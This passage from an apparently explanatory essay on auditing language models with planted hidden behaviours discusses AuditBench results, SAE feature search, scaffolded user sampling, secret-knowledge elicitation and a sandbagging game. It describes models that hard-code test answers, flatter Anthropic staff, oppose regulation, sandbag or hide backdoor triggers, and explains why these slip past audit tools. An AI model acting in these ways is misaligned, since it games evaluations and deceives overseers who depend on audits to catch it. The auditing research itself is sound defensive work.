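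The success also doesn't show that the features cause the model to oppose regulation. The prompts ask an AI about its hidden directives, and a feature for AI oversight could be active on such text in the original Llama too. The name PRISM-4 in the system prompt may by itself activate features for regulation, because the model had read thousands of documents about PRISM-4's views on that subject. In either case, the features would give the agent a useful topic to ask about even if they played no role in the biased answers.

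The model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers has a much narrower trigger. The agent rarely found this behavior by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. Nothing in a question about secret goals indicates that the user is an Anthropic researcher, so a feature for that trigger would probably be inactive on the tool's prompts. Even if a feature for Anthropic were active, it would look harmless in a chatbot answering questions about AI.

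Scaffolded user sampling exposed the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained SFT model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favoritism.

The method recovered the condition itself, which is what an auditor without the trigger needs most. The transcript-trained model produced these users even though it was trained only to predict the assistant's messages. Sampled user messages could also help a feature search, because the auditor could run the SAE on messages that contain the condition and compare the active features with those on ordinary messages. Sampling might fail for a password, since a model can learn to respond to a password without becoming likely to write it.

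### Why useful evidence may not help an agent

*AuditBench* uses the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it. To measure what a tool reveals, the researchers gave its outputs to a judge who knew the planted behavior and asked whether the outputs would help an auditor who didn't. For the SAE tool, each output was the list of features at one token of a single prompt, "What is your goal?" The researchers also used this measure to choose the coherence threshold, so they optimized the list for evidence that someone who knows the answer would recognize.

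An agent that doesn't know the answer has a harder task. Suppose the list always contains 40 themes, one of which points to the planted behavior, and the agent has time to investigate ten. If it chooses at random, it will pick the right theme in 25% of runs. If investigating that theme reveals the exact behavior half the time, the agent will find the answer in 12.5% of runs. A judge that checks only whether the list contains the evidence would still give it full marks in every run.

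Those investigations also take time away from chatting. If they lower the success rate of chat from 35% to 28%, the combined rate is

28% + 72% × 12.5% = 37%

so a list that always contains the right feature improves the result by only two points.

In the model that hard-codes answers to programming tests, the SAE tool returned a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agents saw this and asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but didn't give the model an impossible problem, which would have triggered the behavior. The feature indicated the right subject, but not the trigger or the behavior itself.

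Agents also misread other kinds of evidence besides features. Petri's summaries of the model that grows more enthusiastic described this behavior directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

Some tools also distracted the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model roughly a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs its questions were about Petri's hypotheses. With Petri, the agent succeeded on the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes on the animal-welfare model fell from 60 to 37. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they didn't have.

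In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had unscaffolded text completion, it never called that tool. Underuse is less likely to explain the SAE tool's weak results, since a single call returns all of the tool's output. The agent more likely struggled to decide which features mattered and to turn them into a precise hypothesis.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the researchers think the gap may narrow with more capable agents. But a more capable agent still couldn't identify a condition that never activated a feature on the 50 prompts. Anthropic also found no benefit from SAE features in CHIVE, where the predictor was given the proposed cause and only had to judge whether it was right.

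### Secret knowledge and sandbagging

An audit is easier when the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested models that use a piece of information without admitting they know it. In one case the secret is the user's gender, which the model doesn't reveal when the user asks. The researchers applied an SAE to a middle layer and gave the results to a second, smaller language model, which had to guess the secret in a single turn. They also used the logit lens at the same layer and tried adding random noise to the activations, which might disrupt whatever keeps the model from revealing the secret.

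The guesser received information about the secret in advance, because otherwise a single guess would probably have been wrong. The task is therefore quite different from an open-ended audit. If the guesser is told that the secret is the user's gender, with two possibilities, it will be right half the time without any tool. A 60% success rate would then be a modest improvement, but it would be a very good result on one of the *AuditBench* models.

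Cywiński and colleagues reason that a model must represent secret knowledge internally to use it, so the knowledge should be recoverable from the activations. This argument is good when the secret affects the current answer, as the user's gender does when the model is giving them advice. It doesn't extend to a backdoor on ordinary prompts, because the model isn't using the knowledge there and the trigger may exist only in the weights. An auditor's correct guess also shows only that the activations contain the secret, not that any particular feature causes the model's gendered advice.

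In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the blind team had to identify which models were deliberately underperforming. The team could succeed without explaining what caused the behavior. According to *AuditBench*, black-box access was not enough to identify the underperforming models. The game provides no success rate for SAEs because the blind team never used them.

### Audits of released models

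Developers also audit models without planted behaviors and describe the findings in system cards, the safety reports published with a release. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025, partly with a red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel. In tests on models with planted behaviors, this agent had found 7 of 10, although a person had to review the transcripts it flagged. In the Claude 4 models, it found behaviors that the system card describes, including a "spiritual bliss" state. These findings came from conversations, so they aren't evidence that SAE features help audits. When a system card does cite a feature, readers can't calculate a success rate from it, because nobody knows how many hidden behaviors the search missed. Showing that the feature causes the behavior would also require results from ablation or steering.
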